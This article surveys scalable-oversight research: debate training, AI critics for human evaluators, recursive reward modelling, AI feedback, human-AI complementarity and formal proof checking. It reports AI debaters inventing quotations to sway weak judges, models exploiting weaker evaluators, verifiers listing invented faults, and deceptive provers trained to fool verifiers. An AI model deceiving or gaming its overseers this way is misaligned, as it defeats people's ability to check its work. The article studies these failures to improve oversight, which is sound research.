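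Accuracy could improve even as the judge's verdicts got worse because correct solutions could still earn more reward than wrong ones. In a hypothetical case, the critic persuades the judge to reject 80% of correct solutions and 95% of wrong ones. The judge then accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones, so a correct solution earns four times as much reward on average, even though most verdicts on correct solutions are mistaken. The proposer can learn from this difference until the critic becomes equally convincing against both.

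Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind attribute the contrast between their results and those of Wells and colleagues partly to the task. Qwen3-30B could already solve most of the problems in Wells's study before training, and Wells's team had limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens to leave room for improvement. Kenton's team used harder problems and stronger models. But the main danger was the same in both studies. Bob also dominated the game in Kenton's study until the team limited Bob's critiques. When the team weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before it answered, Bob began inventing quotations and falsely accusing Alice of misreading the problem.

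With this weakened judge, letting Alice reply to Bob made the verdicts more reliable and her solutions more accurate. A reply brought no improvement with the standard judge, and neither did rebuttals in the tests by Elasky and colleagues. Further turns may therefore help mainly when the judge can't recognize a bad critique on its own.

Researchers disagree about whether the critic needs training. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, approximated training in 2026 by sampling many solutions and critiques and selecting those that did best with the judge. On programming problems, selecting the solutions that the judge rated highest lowered accuracy, and adding a critic reversed this effect. Selecting the best critiques as well made no measurable difference. A reply from the proposer helped on programming and puzzles but hurt on formal proofs. The experiment covered 28 questions, too few to detect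 a small effect.

In preliminary runs at Google DeepMind, by contrast, fixed critics did no better than having no critic. The difference may come from how strongly the proposer was optimized. Picking the best of 20 samples can only find tricks that the model already produces occasionally, while long training can teach it to defeat a particular critic, so the critic has to adapt too. If so, short experiments will make fixed critics look safer than they are.

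Kenton and colleagues also rewarded Bob for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, whether Alice was right or wrong. Bob improved slowly, although in other runs it learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. An honest debater can therefore identify the correct answer and still fail to convince the judge, because the judge is too hard to persuade or its verdicts are too noisy to learn from.

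### Judges who already believe something

None of these training experiments used human judges. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people, mostly to judge arguments between copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The topics were ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life. They first recorded each person's general view of their topic, and balanced the groups so that about half began with a true view and half with a false one. Each person then chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate or took part in a consultancy, and chose again.

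Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it almost unchanged, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after. The improvement with debate is statistically significant, but it is a rise from only 38 to 53 correct answers among 92 people. That group also started below the 50% expected from guessing, so it had more room to improve. A separate group started at 52.0% and reached 63.0% after reading a debate and before discussing it together. The first group's improvement is therefore less likely to be a chance recovery from a low start, although the second group's improvement was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

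The advantage over consultancy is less certain. The final scores of 57.6% and 48.8% come from groups of 92 and 80 people, and a gap of that size could easily arise by chance. The study's evidence that people can learn from debates is stronger than its evidence that they learn much more from debates than from a single adviser.

Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of model judges. Without assigned beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite significant. The much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The researchers also instructed judges to hold true or false beliefs. With false beliefs, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 13.1% to 8.1%, so the arguments seem to have entrenched the error. Gemini 2.5 Pro with false beliefs improved from 3.5%, but only to 20.2%.

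Using several judges helped more when the judges were people than when they were models. When Carro and colleagues combined individual human verdicts by a confidence-weighted vote, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debates to 65.3% after them. Panels of copies of Claude Sonnet 4 did not improve significantly, even with seven members. When the copies discussed their verdicts, those in the minority were more likely to give up their answer if it was right than if it was wrong. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-member panels of different models from 58.3% to 64.3%. The researchers had also given these judges varied personal backgrounds, so it isn't clear which kind of diversity helped.

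### Persuasion and the choice of judge

AI systems are already very persuasive without an opponent. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI systems outperformed debate champions and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This is a good reason to distrust consultancy, but it doesn't show who would win a debate, since both debaters can be equally skilled. The outcome then depends on whether the truth gives one of them an advantage. The training experiments suggest that the rules can matter as much. Alice and Bob were the same model, yet Bob won almost every time when he could write as much as he liked.

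The case for debate is therefore strongest when the critic finds errors the judge would miss and the judge can and does check them. Training must also prevent either player from winning by style alone. Elasky and colleagues recommend testing for this gap between critic and judge before relying on debate. Such a test needs questions with known answers, but debate is most useful on questions whose answers aren't known. Developers would therefore have to assume, for example, that a critic that is reliable on code is also reliable on a research plan.

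Weak models don't seem to be good stand-ins for human judges. Carro and colleagues' human judges began close to chance, while the models without assigned beliefs often had the facts already and so had little room to improve. A model told to play someone with a false belief may also be following instructions rather than weighing arguments. Neither failure nor success with model judges therefore shows how debate would work with people, who may tire, have biases of their own and be open to different kinds of manipulation.

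During training, the judge will probably be a model, because reinforcement learning requires far more verdicts than people can give. Kenton and colleagues suggest that developers may use one generation of models to judge the next. The overseer would then be a weaker model, and its mistakes are direct evidence about how debate would work. People might be able to correct such a judge by reading a sample of its debates, but neither Kenton and colleagues nor Wells and colleagues showed their trained debaters to human judges.

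## Giving the evaluator an AI assistant

In assisted evaluation, an AI system helps the evaluator by pointing out possible faults, supplying evidence or suggesting an answer, whereas in debate it is rewarded for winning the judge's verdict. Assisted methods differ in how much of the judging the AI does, from those where a person checks every point in its critique to those where a model gives all the verdicts and people only write the principles it should apply. All of them assume that the evaluator can verify what the assistant points out, and that the assistant's errors differ from those of the system it helps to judge.

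### Critiques for a human evaluator

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) fine-tuned language models to criticise short summaries that each covered one aspect of a text. One summary described the setting of a story as a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the kingdom is in a video game. Someone who has read the story can confirm this at once, even if they had overlooked it. People who saw such critiques found about 50% more flaws than people working alone. When the writer of a summary had set out to mislead, people with critiques found the intended flaw 50% more often.

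The assisted labellers took most of the flaws they reported straight from the model. They took about as many from it as unaided labellers found in total, which suggests that they found fewer themselves than they would have without it.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, applied the idea to programs that ChatGPT had written. They trained a critic from the GPT-4 family, CriticGPT, as follows:

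1. Contractors edit a program to insert subtle bugs, and describe each bug as if they had found it in a code review.
2. The critic writes several critiques of the altered program.
3. The same contractors rate the critiques. They consider, for example, whether a critique mentions the inserted bug and whether it invents others.
4. The overall ratings train a reward model and then the critic, as in RLHF.

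The first step gives the contractors ground truth. On unaltered programs, they agreed less often about which critique was better, and training on those ratings produced worse critics. The researchers also asked contractors to confirm that an existing critic missed each new bug at least once in three attempts, which made the bugs harder to spot.

Contractors reviewing the code themselves caught far fewer of the inserted bugs than CriticGPT did. They had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. On programs with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. McAleese and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to people writing shorter reviews, and secondarily to gaps in their knowledge, such as unfamiliarity with particular Python libraries. CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in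 ChatGPT training data that raters had called "flawless", although most of those tasks did not involve code.

CriticGPT's main weakness was that it invented bugs. Longer critiques mention more real bugs but also more imaginary ones. The researchers controlled this balance by sampling 28 times for each program and selecting the critique with the highest value of

reward-model score + λ × number of passages criticised,

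where a larger λ favours longer critiques. Adding a person improved the balance further. Teams of a contractor and CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. The contractors often deleted the model's comments but less often added their own. Their contribution was therefore mostly to filter out false alarms, and a bug that the critic missed could easily stay unnoticed.

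### Detecting a flaw and stating it

A model may detect that an answer is wrong without being able to state what is wrong with it. To study this, Saunders and colleagues trained a single model to answer questions, to judge whether an answer contains a flaw, and to write critiques. Whatever the model knows when it judges an answer should then also be available when it writes a critique. They read its judgement as a probability,

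Pr(Yes) / (Pr(Yes) + Pr(No)),

where "Yes" means that the answer has a flaw.

One test task was adding six-digit numbers. If an answer gives 505,579 + 900,050 as 1,505,629, a detector only has to report that the sum is wrong, while a critique has to identify the error, which is that the first 5 should be a 4. A person can check this by adding the leading digits, 5 and 9, without redoing the whole sum.

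The researchers found no clear sign that models' ability to explain flaws catches up with their ability to detect them as models grow, and concluded that even their larger models had relevant knowledge that they left out of their critiques. This limits how much a critic can help, because training can reward flaws that the model can detect but never explains to the evaluator. A developer could instead show the evaluator the model's estimated probability that an answer is flawed, but a person can't check that probability the way they can check a wrong digit. They can only decide whether to trust it, which leaves the judgement to the model.

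Those models learned by imitating human critiques. Reinforcement learning has since produced much better critics. McAleese and colleagues estimate, by roughly extrapolating, that ChatGPT would have needed about 30 times as much pre-training compute to match CriticGPT at catching inserted bugs. However, a better critic may also be better at detecting flaws, so this result doesn't show whether the gap between critique and detection has narrowed.

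### Ten flagged claims

Suppose a critic flags ten claims in every report of 1,024 claims. If one claim is false, the ten include it 80% of the time. The overseer checks only the flagged claims, again with a 2% chance of error on each. They catch the false claim with a probability of 0.80 × 0.98, or about 78%. They also wrongly reject a sound report 18% of the time, as they would after any ten checks with this error rate.

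False alarms lead the overseer to reject some false reports for the wrong reason. If we count these too, the overseer rejects 82% of false reports, compared with 19% when checking ten claims at random. The critic makes a nearly useless training signal fairly good without any extra work for the overseer.

Checking each flagged claim three times and taking the majority verdict would cut wrong rejections to about 1%, if the overseer's errors are independent. The main problem would then be false claims the critic didn't flag, which the overseer can't find by checking the ten flagged claims more carefully.

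A 2% error rate may also be too optimistic for these claims, because the critic selects the ones that look suspicious and explains what seems wrong with them. If plausible objections led the overseer to reject 10% of the true claims the critic flags, the overseer would reject 65% of sound reports.

### Asking the assistant questions

An evaluator can also question the assistant. This passes more of the judgement to the machine, because the assistant usually suggests an answer as well as reasons. Bowman and colleagues tried this in the first sandwiching experiment, where people with an assistant outperformed both the assistant alone and unaided people. Participants answered hard multiple-choice questions, some on factual knowledge (MMLU) and others on stories (QuALITY). They reported asking the assistant for specific facts and cross-examining it. Bowman and colleagues presented the result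 as a simple proof of concept.

A later analysis of the same data, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), gives a less encouraging explanation. On the factual questions, people who had more than one exchange with the assistant were less likely to answer correctly. Participants may have answered for themselves when they knew the answer and accepted the assistant's answer when they didn't. This can produce better results than either the person or the assistant alone without anyone recognising a bad answer, but it will help less as models come to know nearly everything that people know.

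Recchia and colleagues therefore chose questions whose answers participants were unlikely to know, about medicine, two areas of law and the artificial language Lojban. In their first study, 192 people each answered four questions with two possible answers each. They knew that the model was usually right, and it answered three of the four correctly. Talking to it raised their accuracy from about 55% to 71%, but they would have reached 75% by accepting all its answers. Showing them an argument for each side beforehand did not significantly improve overall accuracy, though it helped on the questions the model got wrong.

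In the second study, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions. They read GPT-4's answer to a question, then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Afterward, they were more confident in the model's answers, even the wrong ones, despite a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Half of the participants also received research questions written by GPT-4. That half scored 73%, compared with 74% for the others. Experts had judged only about 40% of these questions likely to help.

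Ten other people worked without AI help and also averaged 73%. Two of them scored higher than all 106 assisted participants, and two others scored lower than nearly all of the 106. A group of ten is too small to show that people do better alone. There is stronger evidence that people who see an answer first tend to find support for it.

### Assistants that help to train other assistants

On harder tasks, people may not be able to judge the assistant's help either. Jan Leike and colleagues proposed building up assistants in stages, in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). They call the method recursive reward modelling, and it works as follows:

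1. A user's feedback trains an agent, A_1, through a reward model, as in RLHF.
2. A_1 helps the user evaluate a second agent, A_2, on a harder task. The user's feedback trains A_2 in the same way.
3. The process continues, with agent A_(k−1) helping the user to evaluate agent A_k.

For example, A_1 might find the source passage that a claim relies on, and a person can check A_1's answer by reading the passage. With A_1's help, the person trains A_2 to flag claims that the sources don't support. With A_2's help, they train A_3 to write whole reports.

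The method requires each assistant's task to be simpler and narrower than that of the agent it helps to evaluate. It also relies on work being easier to evaluate than to produce. Leike and colleagues describe it as a form of iterated amplification that uses reward modelling instead of imitation. A_3 can therefore learn to write better reports than the person and A_2 could write together, as long as the two of them can recognise a better report.

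The person gives feedback at every stage, but depends more and more on assistants that earlier assistants helped to train. Suppose A_1 never notices that a journal has retracted a paper. The person may then reward A_2 for not flagging claims based on that paper, and later reward A_3 for making them. Collecting more feedback on A_3 would not help, because the same assistants influence that feedback.

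The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) divides the difficulties into two kinds. The feedback may be too poor to produce an accurate reward model, and people may lack the tools to detect deceptive behaviour in the reward model or the agent. The survey's suggested remedies include correcting the reward model while the agent is still training and giving it separate feedback about unsafe situations.

### AI feedback under written principles

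Constitutional AI, which Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2022, goes further and uses a model instead of people to judge whether individual answers are harmful. People write only a list of principles, the "constitution", for this purpose. In the first stage of training, a model answers a harmful request, criticises its answer using one of the principles, and rewrites it. Developers then fine-tune the model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, the model writes pairs of answers, and a model chooses the one in each pair that fits a principle better. These choices replace the human comparisons that RLHF uses to train for harmlessness, but Bai and colleagues still used human comparisons to train for helpfulness.

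The principles make the standard easy to read and change, and the method saves a lot of human labour, but it doesn't by itself extend anyone's judgement to harder work. A principle favouring the more accurate answer helps only if the model applying it can tell which answer that is. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) adds that an AI evaluator may have hidden biases, and that more powerful models may exploit it. Kenton and colleagues saw such exploitation when they trained a model on a weaker model's verdicts without a critic.

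One response is to check the evaluator with another evaluator. For *DeepSeekMath-V2* (November 2025), DeepSeek used proofs scored by experts to train a verifier that lists the faults in a mathematical proof and scores it 0, 0.5 or 1. But if the reward depends only on the score, the verifier can correctly give a bad proof 0 while listing faults that don't exist. DeepSeek therefore trained a second verifier to check whether the listed faults are real and justify the score, and made the first verifier's reward depend on this check as well. The second verifier's average rating of the first's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the first's scores stayed as accurate as before.

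The second verifier examines only the faults on the list, which makes its task easier but means that it mainly prevents invented faults, not missed ones. The kind of model that supplied the reward also produced the ratings behind the rise to 0.96, so the rise may overstate the improvement. DeepSeek used the first verifier to train a model that writes proofs. In the final rounds of training, repeated checks by the two verifiers replaced the experts' scores.

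### When people stop correcting the model

People who are less accurate than a model are still useful evaluators if they make different mistakes. The two together can then be more accurate than either alone, which researchers call human-AI complementarity. This does not happen automatically, and Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI systems did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

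*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) compared human ratings with those of an AI fact-checker on 1,918 sentences written by Gemini. The fact-checker used a search engine and rated each sentence 50 times. Its confidence was the share of valid ratings that agreed. It rated 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of people. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right 60.5% of the time, while people were right 71.3% of the time. Using the human verdict for those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

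The researchers then gave raters different parts of the fact-checker's output for these difficult sentences. Raters who saw its reasoning and verdict did better when the verdict was right and worse when it was wrong, with no significant overall gain. Among raters who saw only its search results and quotations, accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% when the verdict was right and did not fall when it was wrong. Combining majority votes from raters who had this evidence with the fact-checker's confident ratings gave an overall accuracy of 91.3%.

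By a later round, raters had gained practice and their average unaided accuracy on all the sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The evidence no longer helped significantly, and adding the fact-checker's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. Hiding the verdict may not always work either. Recchia and colleagues point out that evaluators often know, or can guess, what a model has claimed.

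*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) tested a much wider range of tasks. Its 3,957 items came from eight datasets and included deciding whether a chatbot's message is deceptive and whether a household robot should carry out a plan. The researchers collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people and took the most common answer among three raters as the verdict of a human committee. Unaided committees were right on 62.5% of the items and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 65.3%. On 12.7% of the items, the committee was right and Sonnet was wrong, so someone who always knew which of the two to believe would be right on 78.0% of the items.

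The researchers tried two kinds of assistance. In one, Sonnet suggested up to three answers with reasons, in random order and without showing which it preferred. In the other, Gemini 3 Flash divided the item into subtasks, filled in the answers it was confident about, and left the rest to the rater.

| Assistance | Human accuracy, all items | Human accuracy where the model was wrong | Change where the model was right |
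|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested answers from Sonnet | 62.5% → 61.7% | 36.7% → 20.6% | +7.3 points |
| Subtasks from Gemini | 62.5% → 64.5% | 36.2% → 21.8% | +11.5 points |

Overall accuracy hardly changed because the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. The losses matter more for oversight, because an evaluator is most useful where the model is wrong. For example, people's accuracy in judging unsafe robot plans fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with suggested answers and to 84.9% with subtasks.

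Offering alternatives did little to prevent this. On the deception task, when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another of its suggestions was right, only 11% of the raters who chose a suggestion picked the right one. In one conversation, a chatbot gave an answer that assumed the user was male, then said it had no information about the user's gender. All three unaided raters called this deceptive. Two of the three raters who saw Sonnet's suggestions did not, although one of the suggestions was the correct reading. On some datasets, the subtasks left people little to do. For questions about different cultures, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the subtasks, so raters mostly reviewed its answers.

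The study can't prove that assistance caused the decline, because the researchers collected data for each condition separately and the available records don't establish that they assigned people at random. Only 11 people gave the unaided judgements about robot plans. Each kind of assistance also used a different model, so the results can't separate the effect of the method from that of the model. Over-reliance is still the most likely explanation, because human accuracy fell sharply on the cases each model got wrong, and Jain and colleagues found the same pattern when raters saw an AI system's reasoning and verdict.

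Shi and colleagues also tried to choose automatically between the human's answer and the model's. They tested 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and sources. Even with the best selection rule for each combination, choosing automatically was on average 0.3 percentage points worse than always using the better source. Jain and colleagues' method worked because the fact-checker was usually less confident when it was wrong. Shi and colleagues' models often gave wrong answers confidently, especially on the safety and deception tasks, so the rules did not send those items to people.

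### Mistakes that the assistant shares

A second judge can help more when its errors overlap less with the first judge's. Shi and colleagues measured this overlap with a correlation that is 1 if two judges fail on exactly the same items and 0 if their failures are unrelated. The correlation was 0.41 between people and models and 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini. Although people were slightly less accurate than Gemini overall, they corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets.

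The share of items where people can correct the model is

Pr(human right, model wrong) = Pr(human right) × Pr(model wrong) − C,

where C is the covariance of their errors, meaning how much more often they fail together than they would if their errors were unrelated. For unaided people and Sonnet, the product is 0.625 × 0.347, or 21.7%. Overlapping errors reduced the actual share to 12.7%.

Assistance increases C. The study's accuracy figures imply that the correlation between people's errors and Sonnet's rose from about 0.39 to 0.62 when people saw Sonnet's suggestions. With Gemini's subtasks, it rose from about 0.41 to 0.68. The errors of people with an assistant were no more independent of the assistant's errors than another model's would have been.

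Replacing people with more models has a similar drawback. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel and colleagues measured how similar models' mistakes are after adjusting for accuracy. Models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, and more capable models made more similar mistakes. If this trend continues, a critic from the newest generation will find more errors overall but may be worse at finding the ones its own generation tends to make.

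In the report example, adding a second critic that also flags the false claim 80% of the time would reduce the share of missed false claims from 20% to 4%, if the two critics' misses are unrelated. If they always miss the same claims, the share stays at 20%. The critic can also share mistakes with the system that wrote the report. Suppose half of the false claims come from these shared mistakes, and the critic flags them no more often than it flags true claims, about 1% of the time. The overseer would then reject only about 51% of false reports instead of 82%.

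Tests with planted faults can hide this problem. Contractors made up the bugs they inserted for CriticGPT, so a critic could find most of them and still overlook the mistakes it would make itself. McAleese and colleagues also tested their critic on bugs that ChatGPT had produced on its own, but only those a person had already caught. Neither test measures how often a critic finds the errors that people and models both tend to miss.

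## Requiring answers in a form that can be checked

An AI critic tends to miss mistakes that the system it reviews also makes, because both are language models. A program that follows fixed rules doesn't share this weakness, but it can check only work in the right form. The methods in this family leave the overseer unchanged and require the prover, the system that produces an answer, to attach a justification that a weaker verifier can check, and they reject any answer without one.

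The required form can be as strict as a proof that a computer checks line by line, or as loose as an explanation that a person can follow in 45 seconds. A stricter form gives a stronger guarantee but fits fewer kinds of work.

### Completeness and soundness

A check can fail by rejecting good work or by accepting bad work. *Essentially optimal interactive certificates in linear algebra* (2014) gives the standard terms for the properties that prevent these errors. Completeness means that the prover can convince the verifier of a true statement, and soundness means that no prover can convince the verifier of a false one. A useful check needs both, because a verifier could be complete just by accepting everything or sound just by rejecting everything.

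The simplest checkable form is a certificate, which the prover writes down once. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) compares checking it to reading a proof in a book, where the reader can't ask the author anything. For example, a prover can show that a graph has a Hamiltonian cycle, a round trip that visits every vertex exactly once, by writing down the cycle as a short certificate. Nobody knows a short certificate for showing that a graph has no such cycle.

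Sometimes the verifier can ask questions instead of reading a certificate. Suppose a prover claims that two graphs have different structures. The verifier secretly picks one, shuffles the names of its vertices, and asks which graph it started from. If the structures differ, a capable prover can always tell. If they are the same, the shuffled graph contains no clue, so the prover can only guess. A false claim passes 20 rounds with probability (1/2)^20, or less than one in a million, even though the verifier never compares the graphs itself.

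Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced such interactive proofs in the 1980s. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) describes each one by its completeness error, the limit on how often the verifier rejects a true claim, and its soundness error, the limit on how often the verifier accepts a false one. In the graph example, the completeness error is zero and the soundness error halves with every round.

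### What a proof assistant guarantees

The strictest form in practical use is a proof written for a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a formal argument. One example is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura developed at Microsoft Research. In Lean, a mathematical statement becomes a type in a programming language and a proof becomes a program of that type, as The Indian Express explains in *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*. A small part of Lean, the kernel, checks the program against a fixed set of logical rules.

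Lean's kernel comes close to an ideal verifier because it is far simpler than the systems whose work it checks, and persuasive writing can't change its result. Lean has had bugs, but programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others.

A trustworthy check can therefore confirm a proof that is far beyond any human reader. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he and the company's model Claude had found a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem. He published it as about 17 million lines of Lean. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the non-profit that develops Lean ran the code through the checker and declared "full confidence" in the proof the next day.

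Completeness is harder to achieve. Lean accepts any valid formal proof, but somebody has to write one, and without it the checker cannot distinguish a true claim from a false one. *(auto)formalization, but why* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of the Liquid Tensor Experiment, which the mathematician Peter Scholze proposed in December 2020 to check a theorem of his own. A large team finished it in July 2022. Since then, AI systems have taken over much of this work. *M2F* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that translates whole textbooks and research papers into Lean, whereas earlier systems handled isolated theorems and short passages.

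As Lee puts it, a successful check establishes the formal statement relative to the axioms and assumptions used. The statement may still not mean what its author intended. For example, Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so Lean evaluates 3 − 5 as 0 when working with them. A careless translation of "n − 5 is never negative" can therefore be proved, although the ordinary claim is false when n is 3. Also, if a statement's assumptions contradict each other, any conclusion can be proved from them.

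The same problem affects software. Someone who asks for a program that sorts a list might require a proof that the output is always in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input, and the proof checker can't detect that this requirement is missing.

### The 722 manuscripts

In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts, more than reviewers could quickly read. They came from an unreleased model that had attempted about 4,000 problems. The manuscripts cover 372 families of related results, and many include Lean proofs. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, most results came from one fixed procedure that used about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing per result. OpenAI warned that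 some results without a formal proof could contain errors.

OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts the day after releasing them. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reported that OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing proofs and correcting claims among other changes. A proof assistant checks signs routinely, but a person with hundreds of manuscripts to read would find this laborious.

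Infobae reported in *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. If each family has one main result, that is roughly 156 of 372. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the work to be correct or repairable, but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worried mainly about results without a Lean proof. Alex Townsend of Cornell University said OpenAI should have released the formally verified manuscripts first.

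Townsend's suggestion amounts to the rule behind this family of methods, that an answer counts only once it passes the check. The rule would have held back more than half of the main results, including many that are probably right. An overseer who trains a model this way gives no reward for a correct proof that the model can't formalize. That is a real drawback, but the alternative is to rely on a small number of experts to check hundreds of difficult arguments. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked through 30 of the manuscripts in his own field, number theory. He found seven of them relevant and only one formally verified.

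### Someone has to read the statements

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, distinguish two tasks that people often confuse. In the first, a person has already translated a theorem correctly into Lean, and an AI system has to supply a formal proof. If Lean accepts the proof, and it contains no added axioms or uses of "sorry", a placeholder for skipped steps, the theorem is true. In the second, the AI system translates a whole text, including the definitions, theorems and written arguments, and Lean may accept code that proves something different from the text. Training that rewards any accepted code could encourage the system to replace the original statements with ones that are easier to prove.

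Their main example is OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, which the company announced in September 2026 with a Lean proof. Bastounis and colleagues found that the formal proof doesn't correspond to the written one. Hansen thinks the Lean code does reflect a solution to the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The mismatch matters little to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but someone who plans to reuse a step from the paper has no assurance that the step is sound.

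Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is, in general, harder than any computational problem, including deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. This rules out a perfect automatic translator for all possible texts. The proof is of little use for estimating how often a good translator errs on ordinary papers, so the mistranslations the researchers found are more informative for an overseer.

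An overseer can fix the statements before the AI system starts and store them where it can't alter them. The blogger gasstationmanager, who formalizes theorems with AI systems, keeps a separate folder that contains only the theorem statements (*Updates*, 2026). Two programs, SafeVerify and Comparator, then compare each finished proof with those statements. This leaves the overseer much less to read. In August 2026, OpenAI attached a formal proof to each of ten results it released in a 249-page document (noze, *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, 2026). Someone who trusts Lean can read the formal statements and the definitions they use, and let Lean check the arguments.

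Suppose the report of 1,024 claims is about mathematics. An AI system formalizes and proves 1,000 of the claims in Lean, but the other 24 can't be formalized, perhaps because they are judgments that a method is practical or a result is important. The overseer checks those 24 by hand and errs 2% of the time. The chance of at least one wrong verdict among them is 1 − 0.98^24, or 38%. When the overseer checked all 1,024 claims by hand, at least one wrong verdict was almost certain. Taking the majority verdict of three independent checks per claim would reduce the 38% to about 3%.

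Someone must still read 1,000 formal statements to confirm that they match the report. Formalization helps only if this comparison is easier than judging the claims themselves. If the reader gets 2% of the statements wrong, that adds about 20 wrong verdicts, and formalization has helped very little. At an error rate of 0.1%, the reader would make one mistake on average, with a 63% chance of making at least one.

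These mistakes may also be linked. If 300 statements use the same wrong definition, all 300 may mean something other than what the report says. But a reader who notices the error can correct all of them at once, so the definitions deserve the most careful reading.

### Models that prove their own answers

Many useful questions have a simpler test than a full formal proof. Amit and colleagues (2024) train what they call a self-proving model, which answers a question and then proves that particular answer to a fixed, hand-written verifier.

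Finding a greatest common divisor shows how such a test can work. Suppose a model outputs 21 as the largest number that divides both 1,071 and 462, along with the equation 7 × 462 − 3 × 1,071 = 21. The verifier confirms that 21 divides both numbers and that the equation holds. Any number that divides both 1,071 and 462 must also divide the left side of the equation, so it must divide 21 and can't be larger. No equation of this form could support the wrong answer 7, which also divides both numbers, because adding or subtracting multiples of 1,071 and 462 always gives a multiple of 21.

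*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* explains that soundness has to hold against every possible prover, while researchers measure the model's ability to convince the verifier as an average over a range of questions. As a result, when a self-proving model convinces its verifier 95% of the time, the user knows exactly which answers lack a proof, whereas the user of an ordinary model that is right 95% of the time doesn't know which answers are wrong.

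This guarantee requires a sound test for each kind of question, and for most questions nobody has designed one. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) therefore let the verifier learn as well. A small trusted network learns to question stronger, untrusted networks that it can't inspect. They tested this on comparing graphs and checking whether programs are correct. A learned verifier could in principle handle questions for which people can't write a test. But no theorem guarantees its soundness, and a prover may find arguments that exploit gaps in what the verifier has learned.

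Using a language model as the verifier brings the same risk. *Trust but Verify* (2026) builds on earlier work on interactive proofs with human verifiers, which assumed that the verifier can confirm valid responses and find errors before becoming too tired. The paper points out that a language model near the limit of its competence may reject sound arguments and accept flawed ones. It therefore claims no formal guarantee and examines only whether questioning helps separate reliable answers from unreliable ones. Extra rounds of questions, like repeated votes on a claim, don't help with flaws the verifier misses every time.

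### Training for readability

The loosest requirement is that the answer comes with an explanation that a weaker reader can follow well enough to notice mistakes. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI call this property legibility in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), and they found that ordinary training can destroy it. When they rewarded a model only for correct answers to grade-school mathematics problems, the model began to solve each problem in several ways, and its solutions later became largely unintelligible. Contractors with 45 seconds per solution judged these later solutions less accurately and more slowly than solutions from before the training.

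The remedy builds on the prover-verifier game, which Anil and colleagues proposed in 2021 and tested on toy problems. Kirchner and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family and problems with known answers. Their version runs as follows:

1. Divide the problems into two halves, one for training the verifier and one for training the prover.
2. Train a small verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. Its examples come from a starting model and from the provers of earlier rounds.
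3. Assign a much larger prover one of two roles at random, helpful or deceptive, for each problem.
4. Reward the helpful prover for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly. Reward the deceptive prover for incorrect solutions that the verifier scores highly.
5. Return both models to their starting state, add the new prover's solutions to the verifier's examples, and repeat from step 2.

The helpful and deceptive provers are the same model given different instructions. In each round, the next verifier learns from subtler mistakes, so the helpful prover has to write solutions that a small model can tell apart from convincing but incorrect ones.

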